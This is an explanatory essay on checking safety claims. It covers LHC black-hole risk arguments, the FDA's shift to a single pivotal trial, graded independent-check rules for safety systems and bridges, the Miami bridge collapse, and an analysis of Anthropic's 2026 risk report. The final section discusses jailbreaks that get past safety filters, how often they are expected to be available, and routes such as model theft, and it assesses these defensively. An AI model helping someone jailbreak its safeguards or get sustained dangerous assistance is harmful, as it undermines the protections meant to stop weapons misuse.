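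He also noticed that the conclusion became stronger at each stage, though nobody had added evidence. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger". The committee called the group's work "proof" and wrote that it excluded "any possibility" of danger from black holes. One would normally expect a reviewer to find a few reasons for more caution.

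Ellis and colleagues still put the evaporation argument first and added others in case it failed, so Johnson is less fair when he says that CERN abandoned it. But he is right that between 1999 and 2008 physicists changed their main reason for confidence twice and were about equally confident each time.

The first detailed outside criticism came in August 2008 from Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist writing in his own time. He used a different model of black holes, by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms. In that model, a black hole might release as much energy as a large nuclear explosion every second without having the same effect on white dwarfs. He also argued that Giddings and Mangano had assumed a minimum size for the black holes, and that smaller ones might pass through a white dwarf. He suggested raising the LHC's energy in steps. His paper was partly a review of Giddings and Mangano's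 argument and partly an independent assessment.

Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days, shortly before the LHC was due to start. They argued that Plaga had applied a formula inconsistently and that his scenario was implausible. By Johnson's account, they did not answer the point about size. The following year Casadio, Harms and a colleague studied the question and argued against any danger. Their study is a better answer to Plaga's first argument than the hurried reply, because they had developed the model he used. His second argument apparently had no published answer when Johnson wrote.

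Running the LHC for a few weeks could not have settled the argument over its safety, because on Giddings and Mangano's own figures, a stable black hole could sit inside the Earth for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone noticed. Yet the physicist John Ellis, a member of the safety group, told CERN staff in 2008 that the best way to end the argument was to get the LHC working, because within weeks everyone would know that the group was right.

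### How small the remaining doubt had to be

Ord and colleagues applied their formula for argument failure to the LHC. They admired the layered argument but asked how reliable it would need to be. With 6.5 billion people alive, and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths chosen for illustration, the part of the risk that comes from argument failure must satisfy

6.5 × 10^9 × P(argument fails) × P(disaster if it fails) ≤ 1,000

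so the two probabilities multiplied together must be no more than about 1.5 × 10^-7. Ord and colleagues allowed the argument a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, which they considered generous after what had happened with RHIC. The chance of disaster given failure would then have to be below about 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume so low a value without a substantive argument, and nobody had offered one.

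A limit of 1,000 deaths is generous. Kent guessed that most people would accept no more than about ten from a physics experiment, which would lower the 0.15 per cent to 0.0015 per cent.

Defenders of the LHC could probably have met the first target. If the safety paper were wrong, a disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right kind and black holes that didn't decay. Someone who gave each of those a 1 in 100 chance would get 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 per cent, before considering whether the black holes would be neutral and grow quickly. That is well below 0.15 per cent, though not below 0.0015 per cent. But multiplying the chances assumes they are independent, and physics strange enough to upset one expectation could easily upset another. It would still have been useful for someone at CERN to write down the argument so that outsiders could criticise it.

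### Theory, stakes and limits

Many physicists thought all this was beside the point. Busza's group held that theory alone "firmly excluded" a strangelet disaster, and that the bounds from the Moon were extra. Bethe similarly thought it meaningless to speak of a probability that the atmosphere would burn, because the necessary conditions could not arise. If they are right, multiplying a bound by the world's population reflects only the limits of the astronomical data, not the danger. Later evidence also supports their view. Ellis and colleagues report that RHIC's measurements matched a simple model of particle production, under which strangelets are even less likely at the LHC.

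Kent accepts that this position may be defensible, but it was not the argument Brookhaven had made to the public. He also warns against treating theory and observation as separate safeguards. The astronomical bounds depend on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form and travel, so if the theory is wrong, the bounds may be wrong too.

Kent and Johnson both want people with no stake in an experiment to help assess it. Johnson thinks a physicist with private doubts had little to gain by voicing them, and wants courts to examine how a laboratory reached its conclusions and what pressures its staff were under. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist, proposed that one team assess the risk as objectively as it could while another tried to show that the experiment was dangerous.

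Hardly anyone outside particle physics can follow the physics, and even Kent did his work with financial support from CERN. But the record suggests that some mistakes take less expertise to find than others. Kent's main criticisms needed only a grasp of probability, and a law professor found the error in Kent's own figure. Finding the effect of extra dimensions, or judging whether Plaga's black holes made sense, took specialists. An outside panel would therefore need some members who know the field well, and they are the people most likely to have a stake in it.

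Kent also proposed agreeing on an acceptable risk before anyone does the calculation. He derived one possible limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which capped the risk of killing about five people at one in a million per year. Scaled up to the world's population, the limit is about one in 10^15 per year. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which a risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent objects that an existing danger does not justify adding another.

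Whether a bound counts as safe can depend on which of the two limits is applied. Dar's bound of two in a billion per year narrowly fails the asteroid test and exceeds Kent's limit by a factor of two million. Tegmark and Bostrom's bound of one in a trillion per year is a thousand times lower than the asteroid test requires, but a thousand times higher than Kent's limit. Brookhaven had adopted neither limit when it started RHIC, so its physicists could call any bound they obtained safe.

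## Clinical trials: from two pivotal trials to one

To sell a new medicine in the United States, a company normally needs at least one *pivotal trial*, a clinical trial designed to supply the main evidence for approval. The company typically assigns patients at random to the drug or a placebo. Unlike Brookhaven's physicists, it has to state in advance what it will measure and how strong the result must be. For decades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually expected two successful pivotal trials before approving a drug. In February 2026 its leaders announced that the default would be one.

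Until 1962, American law required companies to show only that their drugs were safe. Congress, worried about unsupported claims and high prices, then also required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA's *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998) explains that the agency took the plural "investigations" to mean at least two trials, each convincing on its own. In 1997 Congress made clear that the FDA could also accept one such trial plus "confirmatory evidence". The FDA had already occasionally accepted a single trial. For example, it approved timolol for heart-attack survivors after one trial showed a large drop in deaths, because giving more patients a placebo would have been unethical.

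The 1998 guidance gives four reasons for wanting a second trial. The first trial may have a bias that nobody noticed. A useless drug may pass by luck. A result from one hospital may depend on that hospital's patients or their diet. Occasionally, a researcher commits fraud.

### Passing by luck

Companies usually test their drugs at a *significance level* of 0.025, which means that a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. If two trials are independent, the chance that it passes both is

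0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625

Out of 10,000 useless drugs, 250 would pass one trial and about six would pass two.

This assumes that the company runs only two trials. American law does not say what share of a drug's trials must succeed, according to *Regulators, Pivotal Clinical Trials, and Drug Regulation in the Age of COVID-19*, so a company could in theory keep going until it had two successes. The chance that a useless drug passes at least two out of n trials is

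1 − 0.975^n − n × 0.025 × 0.975^(n−1)

That comes to 0.6 per cent for five trials and 2.5 per cent for ten. A company that ran ten trials of a useless drug would therefore pass the two-trial rule about as often as a company that ran one trial would pass a one-trial rule. The FDA guards against this by looking at all the trials, including the failures, but it does not require every trial to succeed. For example, about half of the trials that companies submitted for 12 antidepressants between 1987 and 2004 were negative.

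How strongly a pass suggests that a drug works also depends on how likely the drug was to work before the trial. Suppose an effective drug passes a trial 90 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 drugs that each have a 1 in 10 chance of working, about 100 work, and about 90 of those pass. Of the 900 or so useless ones, about 22 pass. About one in five of the drugs that pass are therefore useless. The table shows the chance that a drug works after different results.

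| Trial results | Drug with a 1 in 10 chance beforehand | Drug with a 1 in 2 chance beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 80% | 97% |
| One pass and one failure | 29% | 79% |
| Two passes | 99.3% | 99.9% |

A second trial is worth much more for the long shot than for the drug that already looked promising.

### One large trial with a stricter threshold

A company could instead put all its patients into one trial and test at a significance threshold of 0.000625, which gives a useless drug the same chance of passing as two ordinary trials. *Should the two‐trial paradigm still be the gold standard in drug assessment?* (Zhan, Kunz and Stallard, 2022) compares the two approaches. The single trial is better if the drug works equally well in both groups of patients. For example, if an effective drug has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of two equal trials, it has an 81 per cent chance of passing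 both. It would have about a 91 per cent chance of passing one trial with the same total number of patients, even at the stricter threshold.

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, was therefore right about the statistics when he argued in December 2025 that one well-designed trial can match the statistical power of two. STAT reported his argument in *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*.

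The advantage can become a weakness if the drug works in only some patients. Suppose that a drug does nothing for people with severe disease, but helps people with mild disease enough that a trial in that group would pass 99 per cent of the time. A separate trial in the severe group would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. If the company pooled the same patients in one trial, the strong effect in the mild cases would give that trial about a 42 per cent chance of passing, and doctors might then give the drug to severely ill people it can't help.

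A stricter threshold also gives little protection against a flaw in the trial itself. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes trials in which patients can tell from a drug's effects that they are taking it. That knowledge can distort results such as how far they walk in six minutes. Suppose this makes a useless drug appear to improve results by a tenth of a standard deviation. A trial with 2,500 people in each group would pass the drug at the 0.000625 level about 62 per cent of the time. A larger trial would pass it more often, because it would measure the false gain more precisely.

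Splitting those people between two trials of the same design would hardly help, because both trials would have the same flaw and the drug would still pass both about half the time. But if the second trial measured something that patients' guesses can't affect, such as survival, the drug would pass both only about 1.8 per cent of the time. In 1998, the FDA objected to calling the second trial a "replication" for the same reason. An exact repeat can be a poor choice because it keeps the biases of the original design.

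A single trial can partly protect against local problems if it covers many hospitals and none accounts for most of the benefit. It can also measure several outcomes. But the FDA warned in its 2019 draft of the same guidance that two consistent findings within one trial do not protect against biased conduct, biased analysis or fraud.

All these calculations concern the risk that a useless drug will look useful. Careless work often lowers that risk, because missed doses and muddled records blur the difference between the groups. But some trials aim to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and in those trials carelessness can make success more likely. The FDA points out in its draft that such a success may mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. A developer who claims that an AI model adds no danger has the same problem, because a test with poor elicitation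 will also tend to find no difference.

### What second trials have caught

The FDA's main example is vesnarinone, a drug for heart failure. In an apparently well-designed trial at several centres, it reduced deaths by 60 per cent compared with a placebo, a result far too strong to be explained by chance. In a second trial, the same dose increased deaths by 26 per cent. Patients in the second trial were sicker on the whole, but that doesn't explain the reversal, because the two trials' results also differed among equally sick patients.

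The FDA had refused to approve vesnarinone before the results of the second trial were known. Its reviewers and outside advisers had noticed that higher doses seemed to work less well, that patients' symptoms had not improved, and that measurements of blood flow showed no effect. Reading the evidence carefully gave them good reason to doubt the first trial, whereas a stricter threshold would not have helped. But only the second trial showed that the drug was killing people.

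A second trial doesn't guarantee that the regulator will act on a negative result. Zhan and colleagues recount that the FDA conditionally approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after two trials of identical design, one positive and one negative. The evidence was hard to interpret because the company had stopped the trials early when success looked unlikely and had analysed some results afterwards in ways it had not planned. In the table above, a split result leaves the long shot with a 29 per cent chance of working, well below the 80 per cent after a single success.

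Other drugs have reached patients after a failure in a pivotal trial. RAPS (2023), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported an analysis which found that 21 of the 210 drugs the FDA approved between 2018 and 2021 had missed at least one of their main goals in a pivotal study.

These cases show that second trials can overturn first ones, but not how often they would do so for drugs that now get only one. Measuring this would require second trials of those drugs, which companies seldom have a reason to run after approval. A failed trial also doesn't prove that a drug is ineffective. An effective drug with a 90 per cent chance of passing each trial will fail at least one of two trials 19 per cent of the time, so a strict two-trial rule would reject some effective drugs.

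### Running the analysis again

A second trial is a replication because it produces new data. Drug regulation also relies heavily on recomputation, which needs no new patients. According to its 1998 guidance, the FDA routinely has access to the original trial plan, the primary data and the complete study reports, and it can inspect each clinic's records, so it does not have to accept a company's printed tables.

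The agency's statisticians can use individual patient records to rerun the company's main analysis, which would expose an error like the two lost spreadsheet rows in the first section's hypothetical trial. The FDA's 2026 draft tells companies to describe their main analysis beforehand in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the results. Inspectors who visit the clinic can also compare the company's data with patients' medical files, which can reveal invented patients that rerunning the analysis would miss.

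Reviewers can also go beyond strict recomputation by changing the assumptions. Suppose a trial has 200 people in each group, and 40 drop out of the drug group and 10 out of the placebo group. Among those who finish, 96 of 160 on the drug improve (60 per cent), compared with 95 of 190 on the placebo (50 per cent). If the reviewer counts everyone who dropped out as not having improved, the figures become 96 of 200 and 95 of 200, and the drug's advantage almost disappears. The company's arithmetic was correct, but its conclusion depended on leaving out people who may have stopped because the drug made them feel worse.

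Companies often check their own calculations by *double programming* before submitting them. One programmer writes the code that turns the raw data into a table of results. A second programmer works from the same written specification and produces the same table without looking at the first one's code. They compare the two outputs by computer and track down every difference. This is a good way to find both slips and instructions so vague that two competent people read them differently.

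With double programming, two programmers can still make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson found with their 27 programs. If the specification says to leave out people who dropped out, both programmers will report 60 per cent against 50. They also usually work for the company or its contractor, so they share the same data and interests. Rerunning the analysis can't correct for luck either. If a useless drug was among the 250 in 10,000 that pass by chance, every competent programmer will find that it passed.

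### The case for one trial

*One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced the change in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Vinay Prasad ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products at the time. He and Makary accept that an ineffective drug would pass one trial by chance about 250 times in 10,000, and two trials about 6 times. But they argue that this calculation assumes companies are testing inert substances with little idea of what they do, whereas companies now usually know how a drug is supposed to work and can check whether it hits its target in the body and changes the right measurements in the blood. They also argue that reviewers can examine a single trial more closely, and that a second trial costs tens of millions of dollars and can take years.

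They argue, in effect, that most drugs now belong in the right-hand column of the table above, where one pass is nearly enough. This is clearly true of some drugs, such as their example of imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because of its effect on blood counts. Its mechanism was well understood, and its benefit was so large that the fall in deaths later showed up in national statistics. But imatinib is an easy case, because a second trial matters most for drugs whose effects are too modest to show up in national statistics.

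Biological reasoning has also misled the FDA before. The agency's 1998 guidance describes drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, and others that made failing hearts pump more blood. Doctors expected both kinds to save lives, but the drugs increased deaths. Vesnarinone was also meant to strengthen the heartbeat. Biological knowledge has improved since then, but Prasad and Makary don't estimate how much this has raised the chance that a drug entering a pivotal trial will work.

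They argue more convincingly that repeating a bad trial achieves little. A company can compare its drug with an outdated treatment in two trials as easily as in one. They reserve the right to demand a second trial when a drug's mechanism is vague, or when the first trial measured only a short-term or indirect outcome or had some other weakness.

The FDA was already approving most new drugs on a single trial before the default changed from two pivotal trials to one. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* found that the share of approvals backed by at least two pivotal trials fell from 80.6 per cent in 1995–1997 to 52.8 per cent in 2015–2017. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that 69.4 per cent of the new drugs approved in 2024 rested on a single trial, down from a peak of 76.5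 per cent in 2021. The two studies seem to count trials differently. Narayan and colleagues report that 59.1 per cent of drugs in 2016 had three or more trials, which is hard to reconcile with the other study's 52.8 per cent for two or more. Both still show that the share of approvals backed by more than one trial fell steeply well before the default changed.

### Objections

The law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains why the announcement matters even if most drugs already needed only one trial. Companies used to have to persuade the FDA that a second trial was unnecessary, and now the FDA has to justify asking for one. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told STAT that this was "self disempowerment". Two people inside the FDA's drug centre said anonymously that reviewers saw the change in much the same way.

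Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's cancer centre for years and then briefly its whole drug centre, said that the policy and the way the agency announced it were among his reasons for leaving. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, also reported the views of other former officials. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, called the decision brave but hasty, and asked who had been consulted and what data it was based on. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, thought the other kinds of evidence on the list were reasonable and pointed out that over half of approvals already relied on one trial, but he wanted far more detail than a short article could give.

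Patient advocates were uneasy too. Jeff Allen, who heads Friends of Cancer Research, told STAT that two independent trials give more confidence, especially before a very large number of people take a drug. Steven Grossman, a policy consultant, said in BioSpace's *It's Official* that he had worked on products that had a great first study but did less well in the second. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA Approval of New Drugs* (2026), a newsletter column also published by the consumer group Public Citizen, criticized the FDA for applying its standards inconsistently. In March the agency had approved a new use of leucovorin, a form of folate, based on published case reports and its own review of the literature, without a clinical trial.

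The critics make a good case that the FDA gave up bargaining power and explained itself badly. They say less about whether patients will be worse off. Neither they nor Prasad and Makary compared how drugs approved on one trial have fared with how drugs approved on two have, which would be the most useful evidence either side could offer.

### What replaces the second trial

The June 2026 draft gave some of the missing detail, including two main ways to win approval with one trial. One is to combine an ordinary pivotal trial with strong confirmatory evidence, which the FDA expects to come mostly from other well-controlled trials. Those trials might have tested the same drug against a closely related disease, or tested approved drugs that work in the same way. This is still a kind of replication, though it tests the idea behind the drug rather than the exact claim on its label.

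Alternatively, the company can run one "highly persuasive" trial. It should cover many sites and a broad range of patients, compare the drug with current treatment, and measure an important outcome, such as death or permanent disability. The results should be consistent across outcomes and patient groups, and under different assumptions about missing data. If there was little prior reason to expect the drug to work, the usual 0.025 threshold may be too lenient, but the draft gives no stricter one. For rare or deadly diseases with no good treatment, the FDA may accept a more lenient threshold.

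With a trial this strong, the early research that justified running it can count as the confirmatory evidence. This rule is lenient, because that research may be the reason the drug started with a 1 in 2 chance of working instead of 1 in 10. If so, the 97 per cent in the table already includes it, and counting it again as confirmation adds nothing. The protection then has to come almost entirely from the quality of the single trial.

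The draft still recommends a second trial in some cases, such as when the first left out age groups that will use the drug or included too few people to judge its safety. Even then, the company may propose a better single trial instead. If a company does run two trials, different designs are preferable under the draft, for the same reason the FDA gave in 1998.

The new policy has not changed the law, and the guidance is not binding. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) gives 22 September as the deadline for comments. The 1998 guidance formally remains in place until a final version is published, and none appears to have been published by early December. The industry is already adapting, however. On 3 December, Clinical Supply Leader's column *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* treated one trial as the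 FDA's current standard and advised companies on planning their drug supplies around it.

The FDA now asks for one pivotal trial by default instead of two, along with other supporting evidence. It can do this partly because it has more than sixty years of controlled trials to draw on. A company with the sixth drug of its type can cite trials of the other five, and the draft gives such evidence more weight when the FDA has approved more drugs of that type. A company with the first drug of its type has no such trials to cite, so it has to make its own trial more persuasive or run a second one.

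## Rules that tie the independence of a check to the consequences

FDA reviewers decide drug by drug whether one trial is enough, but engineers who design emergency shutdown systems or motorway bridges can often look up how independent a check has to be. Their rules follow a *graded approach*, which requires deeper and more independent checks when a mistake could have worse consequences.

### A table for choosing the assessor

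IEC 61508 is an international standard for *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on electronic systems doing their job, such as a controller that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Before the hazard is present, someone has to judge whether the system is as safe as it needs to be. In a December 1997 draft of the first edition, IEC (1997) gave the minimum independence of that assessor, which comes to this:

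| Consequence of a failure | Familiar, simple system | Novel or complex system |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person | Independent person |
| One death, or serious permanent injury | Independent person | Independent department |
| Several deaths | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), American government guidance based on the standard, defines an independent person as someone with no part in the work under assessment and no direct responsibility for it. That person can still have the same boss as the designers. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation can belong to the same company if it has its own management and resources.

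In this table, the required independence depends mainly on the consequences. Novelty and complexity can raise it by one step, and only in the two middle rows. Little experience with similar designs, greater complexity, a new design, new technology and a lack of standard features all favour the stricter choice. The company should write down why it chose one column over the other, unless its industry has its own standard. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a supplier's guide, reprints a table from the 2010 edition that keeps the same three kinds of assessor.

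That table grades systems by *safety integrity level*, which states how reliable a safety function has to be. A function that is seldom needed may fail at most once in 10 demands at level 1, and at most once in 10,000 at level 4. At level 4 an independent organisation has to do the check, as Ord and colleagues' argument about very small risk figures would suggest.

The standard's levels of independence are only "highly recommended", and a company can use a less independent assessor if it explains why. Assessors get access to everyone involved and to all relevant information and equipment, but they don't have to repeat any calculation. The managers responsible for the work must also agree to the assessment plan before it can go ahead, so an assessor who wants to investigate something may have to persuade the people who would be embarrassed by the result.

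### Bridges that need an outside checker

Four bridges in Australia, Wales, Germany and Austria failed during construction in the early 1970s. The British government then decided to keep examining designers' criteria and methods but not their computations, and to require a certificate of an independent check. National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025) is a since-superseded version of the modern rules, known as CG 300.

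CG 300 sorts structures into four categories. Category 0 includes single spans of less than 5 metres, and category 1 includes simple spans of 5 to 20 metres. In both, another engineer checks the design and may come from the design team. Category 2 covers structures that don't fit the other categories. A separate team must check these, but it may work for the same company. In category 3, the checking team must come from a different organisation. This category covers complex structures that need sophisticated analysis or have any of 15 listed features, including a novel design, a span of more than 50 metres, post-tensioned concrete (held in compression by tightened steel), and critical parts that are hidden or hard to inspect.

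Before detailed work begins on a category 3 structure, the designer writes an "approval in principle", which records the loads, standards and methods of analysis. The checker and the technical approval authority, which usually acts for the road's owner, must both agree to it. The checker therefore sees the basis of the design, and later its drawings and specifications. The checker is not allowed to see the designer's calculation sheets, and has to build a separate analytical model. The two teams can use different methods, and they may consult each other to make sure their results are comparable.

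Keeping the calculation sheets apart is a good way to stop the checker from repeating a slip. It helps less with a wrong assumption in the approval in principle, because both teams start from that document and only the authority's review could catch the error. Letting the teams compare results early is riskier, because the checker may drift towards the designer's answer, as can also happen in reactor simulations. The rules protect a checker who disagrees by requiring the teams to tell the authority immediately about any dispute they can't settle.

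The ban on exchanging calculations applies in every category, so category 3 mainly adds the requirement that the checker work for a different employer. The designer still proposes the outside firm, but the authority has to agree that it is competent.

### Banks and weapons laboratories

American banks use statistical models to predict, for example, which borrowers will default. *Model validation* is a check, usually by the bank's own staff, of a model's reliability and limits. In April 2026 the three main bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject with new guidance, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

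Banks grade their own models by *materiality*, which combines how much business depends on a model with what the bank uses it for. More material models should get more rigorous validation. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only have to record and monitor it. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation while limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

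The Federal Reserve puts less weight on organisational structure than the engineers do. It wants validators with expertise, objectivity and enough influence to get a model changed, but holds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review and not on how the bank organises it. The guidance is unenforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can act if badly managed models lead to unsafe practices or violations of the law. The guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving".

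A looser rule is easier to defend for banks than for bridges. A model of loan defaults makes thousands of predictions that the bank can compare with what borrowers do, so the bank will find many mistakes before they cost much. But a bank that wants to use a profitable model quickly has an obvious reason to call it immaterial.

The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so the two laboratories that design its nuclear warheads, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, can't compare their predictions with full-scale results. They judge the condition of ageing warheads from simulations, smaller experiments and records of old tests, and each laboratory also assesses the other's designs. Hardly anyone else has the expertise or security clearance to make these assessments. Each laboratory has its own staff and simulation codes, and their long rivalry gives reviewers a reason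 to look for faults. But they depend on the same old tests for data and the same government department for money, so they could share a mistake or a reluctance to report one.

### The bridge that passed its check

On 15 March 2018, a 950-ton concrete span of an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University fell onto a road in Miami, killing a construction worker and five people in vehicles. In its accident report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the collapse to calculation errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers. The span gave way at a joint where two members of its truss met the deck. The load on that joint was almost double FIGG's figure, according to Construction Dive, and FIGG had also overestimated the joint's strength.

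Florida's grading rule correctly identified this bridge as needing an independent check. The state required one for new types of bridge, new materials, new construction methods, unusual connections, and anything outside its standard specifications, and the bridge met all of these criteria. The British rules would also have put it in category 3, because it was novel, post-tensioned and 53 metres long. Florida's manual called for a "comprehensive, thorough independent verification" by a firm with no other role in the project, using different programs and processes from the designer's.

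FIGG had planned for another of its own offices to do the check, and had not budgeted for an outside firm. In June 2016 the state told it to use one. Louis Berger, an engineering company, bid $110,000 for what it called "a very thorough scope", and warned that a lower fee might mean less effort. Two other firms had bid $85,000 and $63,000. The next day Louis Berger agreed to do the same work for $61,000 and cut the time from ten weeks to seven.

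Louis Berger's engineer independently calculated the forces in the members of the finished bridge, using a new model in a different program. He did not analyse the joints between the members or the stages of construction, and the bridge failed at a joint during construction. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that FIGG had not agreed to the time and money. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had changed the contract to exclude the joints. Louis Berger still certified that the plans met state and federal requirements, so a reader of the certificate could not have known that part of the work was missing.

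Louis Berger was not qualified for the job. In 2013, the state had rejected its application to work on complex concrete bridges because its engineers had not documented enough experience, but a technical error put the firm on the state's online list of qualified companies. FIGG never asked for the official letter, and the state did not check its own records when the certificates arrived.

The manual also did not specifically require a check of every joint, although other design rules required the checker to analyse the stages of construction. The NTSB concluded that the collapse might not have happened if the manual had required this and a qualified firm had done the checking. The accident shows that a rule can secure a separate firm, a separate model and a signed certificate without ensuring that anyone examines the part that breaks. It also supports the Federal Reserve's view that rigour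 matters more than organisational separation, though Florida's trouble was partly that nobody enforced the rigour its manual required. One accident can't show how often bought checks fail, since a check that catches an error doesn't lead to an accident report.

Cracks appeared near the joint on 24 February, almost three weeks before the bridge collapsed, and grew to more than 40 times the width that engineers usually accept. FIGG decided to retighten steel rods inside one of the members, and the span collapsed during that work. A change to the design would have needed another independent check, but FIGG's engineer believed the work would only return the span to an earlier condition. The NTSB disagreed and said another firm should have reviewed the plan first.

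### What triggers a stricter check

Six triggers recur in these rules and in the practices of reactor and drug regulators, though no single rule uses all of them.

| Trigger | Example | When people can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | IEC 61508's scale from minor injury to very many deaths | Before the work starts |
| Novelty | Florida's new materials and types of bridge | Before the work starts, and again after any change |
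| Complexity | British structures that need sophisticated analysis | Mostly before the work starts |
| Thin margin | A predicted fuel temperature close to a reactor's limit | After the first calculation |
| Reliance on one result | A drug with a single pivotal trial | When someone plans the evidence |
| Little chance to learn from small failures | A warhead that nobody can test, or a bridge part that nobody can inspect | Before the work starts |

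Severity, novelty and complexity need to be judged early, because they determine whom to hire and how much time to allow. Under IEC 61508 the company makes the judgement and should record its reasons for choosing between two levels. A bank also judges its own models. In Britain the designer of a structure proposes a category, and the approval authority can raise or lower it. The British arrangement is the soundest of these, because the designer knows the structure best but saves money if the category is low, so someone else should be able to change it.

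A wide margin is a weaker reason to skip a check than it seems, because the margin comes from the calculation that needs checking. FIGG's errors, for example, made the joint seem stronger and less heavily loaded than it was. The nuclear regulator's guide lists how far a result is from the limit as one reason for recalculating, but none of the rules in this section uses it to decide when a check is required.

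A rule that requires outside checks only for complicated structures might miss a simple one whose safety depends on a single calculation. CG 300 lists "high structural redundancy" as a reason for an outside check, presumably because a structure that can carry its load along many paths is harder to analyse. The Florida bridge, by contrast, had a single row of truss members, so nothing else could carry the load when one joint failed. The Federal Reserve comes closest to covering this kind of dependence, by telling banks to consider whether several models rely on the same assumptions, data or methods.

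Small failures are only useful as lessons if someone has to act on them. Everyone involved in the Florida bridge knew about the cracks, but nobody closed the road. A change of plan also requires a new judgement about novelty, usually from people who are by then in a hurry. CG 300 requires the authority's agreement before work begins on any part where a new construction process would affect the structure differently from what the designer assumed. In Florida, the engineer who had designed the cracking bridge decided that the repair did not count as a change.

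## What a frontier AI risk estimate is made of and which parts can be repeated

A frontier AI risk estimate has parts that can be examined separately, ranging from test scores to guesses about how a terrorist would spend several months. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how these parts fit together, because the company set out much of its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, is now well behind the company's best, but that doesn't change the structure of the argument.

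### From a threat to "very low"

The section on known biological and chemical weapons begins with a *threat model*, an account of who might do harm and how. Anthropic worries about individuals or small groups with limited resources, and prioritises diseases that could cause a pandemic. It expects making such a weapon to take months, and a non-expert to need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or longer. This is more thorough than usual, since Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. But Anthropic gives no probability that anyone will try, or that they will succeed.

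Numbers first appear in the capability evaluations. On a multiple-choice test of virology, Opus 4.6 scored 48 per cent, against 22 per cent for human experts. On two longer tasks about acquiring a pathogen, the company reports scores of 0.89 and 0.91, both above 0.8, its threshold for requiring stronger safeguards. The 0.89 is the score of an older model, Sonnet 4.5, which did better on that task than Opus 4.6.

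The next part is a study of how much the model helps people. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and another had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from Deloitte, a consultancy, gave the internet group an average score of 25 per cent and the group with Claude Opus 4 63 per cent, give or take 13 points. The second score is 2.53 times the first, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times.

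A ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70 per cent, which is within the margin of error for Opus 4 (50 to 76 per cent), so the trial doesn't show that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It is stronger evidence that the weaker Sonnet 4 was below it. Sonnet 4's users scored 42 per cent, give or take 11 points, and even the top of that range is only 2.1 times the internet group's score, if that score was exactly 25 per cent.

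Anthropic did not run the trial on Opus 4.6. It reserves these expensive studies for weaker models, where a good result could justify lighter safeguards. Its strongest models get the heavier safeguards without waiting for proof that they are needed. This policy is cautious, but it makes the case for Opus 4.6 depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards work.

The main safeguard is a set of filters that block dangerous requests from users and dangerous answers from the model. To get past them, an attacker needs a *jailbreak*, a technique for making a model answer questions it should refuse. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works on a whole range of dangerous questions, and more than 100 hackers take part each month. Anthropic knew of no public jailbreak of this kind since May 2025, and it expects highly effective ones to be publicly available on at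 most one day in 5 to 10.

That forecast allows 37 to 73 days a year, and the danger depends on whether those days are consecutive. Five weeks in a row could be enough for an attacker who needs sustained help, while 35 scattered days might be nearly useless. Anthropic admits that it took longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that hackers reported privately, so long stretches are a real possibility.

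Anthropic then considers seven other ways to get lasting help from the model, such as stealing it or buying a jailbreak on the black market. It has redacted one and calls four of the others unlikely. Anthropic doesn't say whether "unlikely" means, for example, one chance in 100 or one in 10,000 for each, so the combined chance of those four could be as high as 4 in 100 or no higher than 4 in 10,000. It concludes that its models' contribution to the risk is "very low but not negligible", without giving a probability or a formula.

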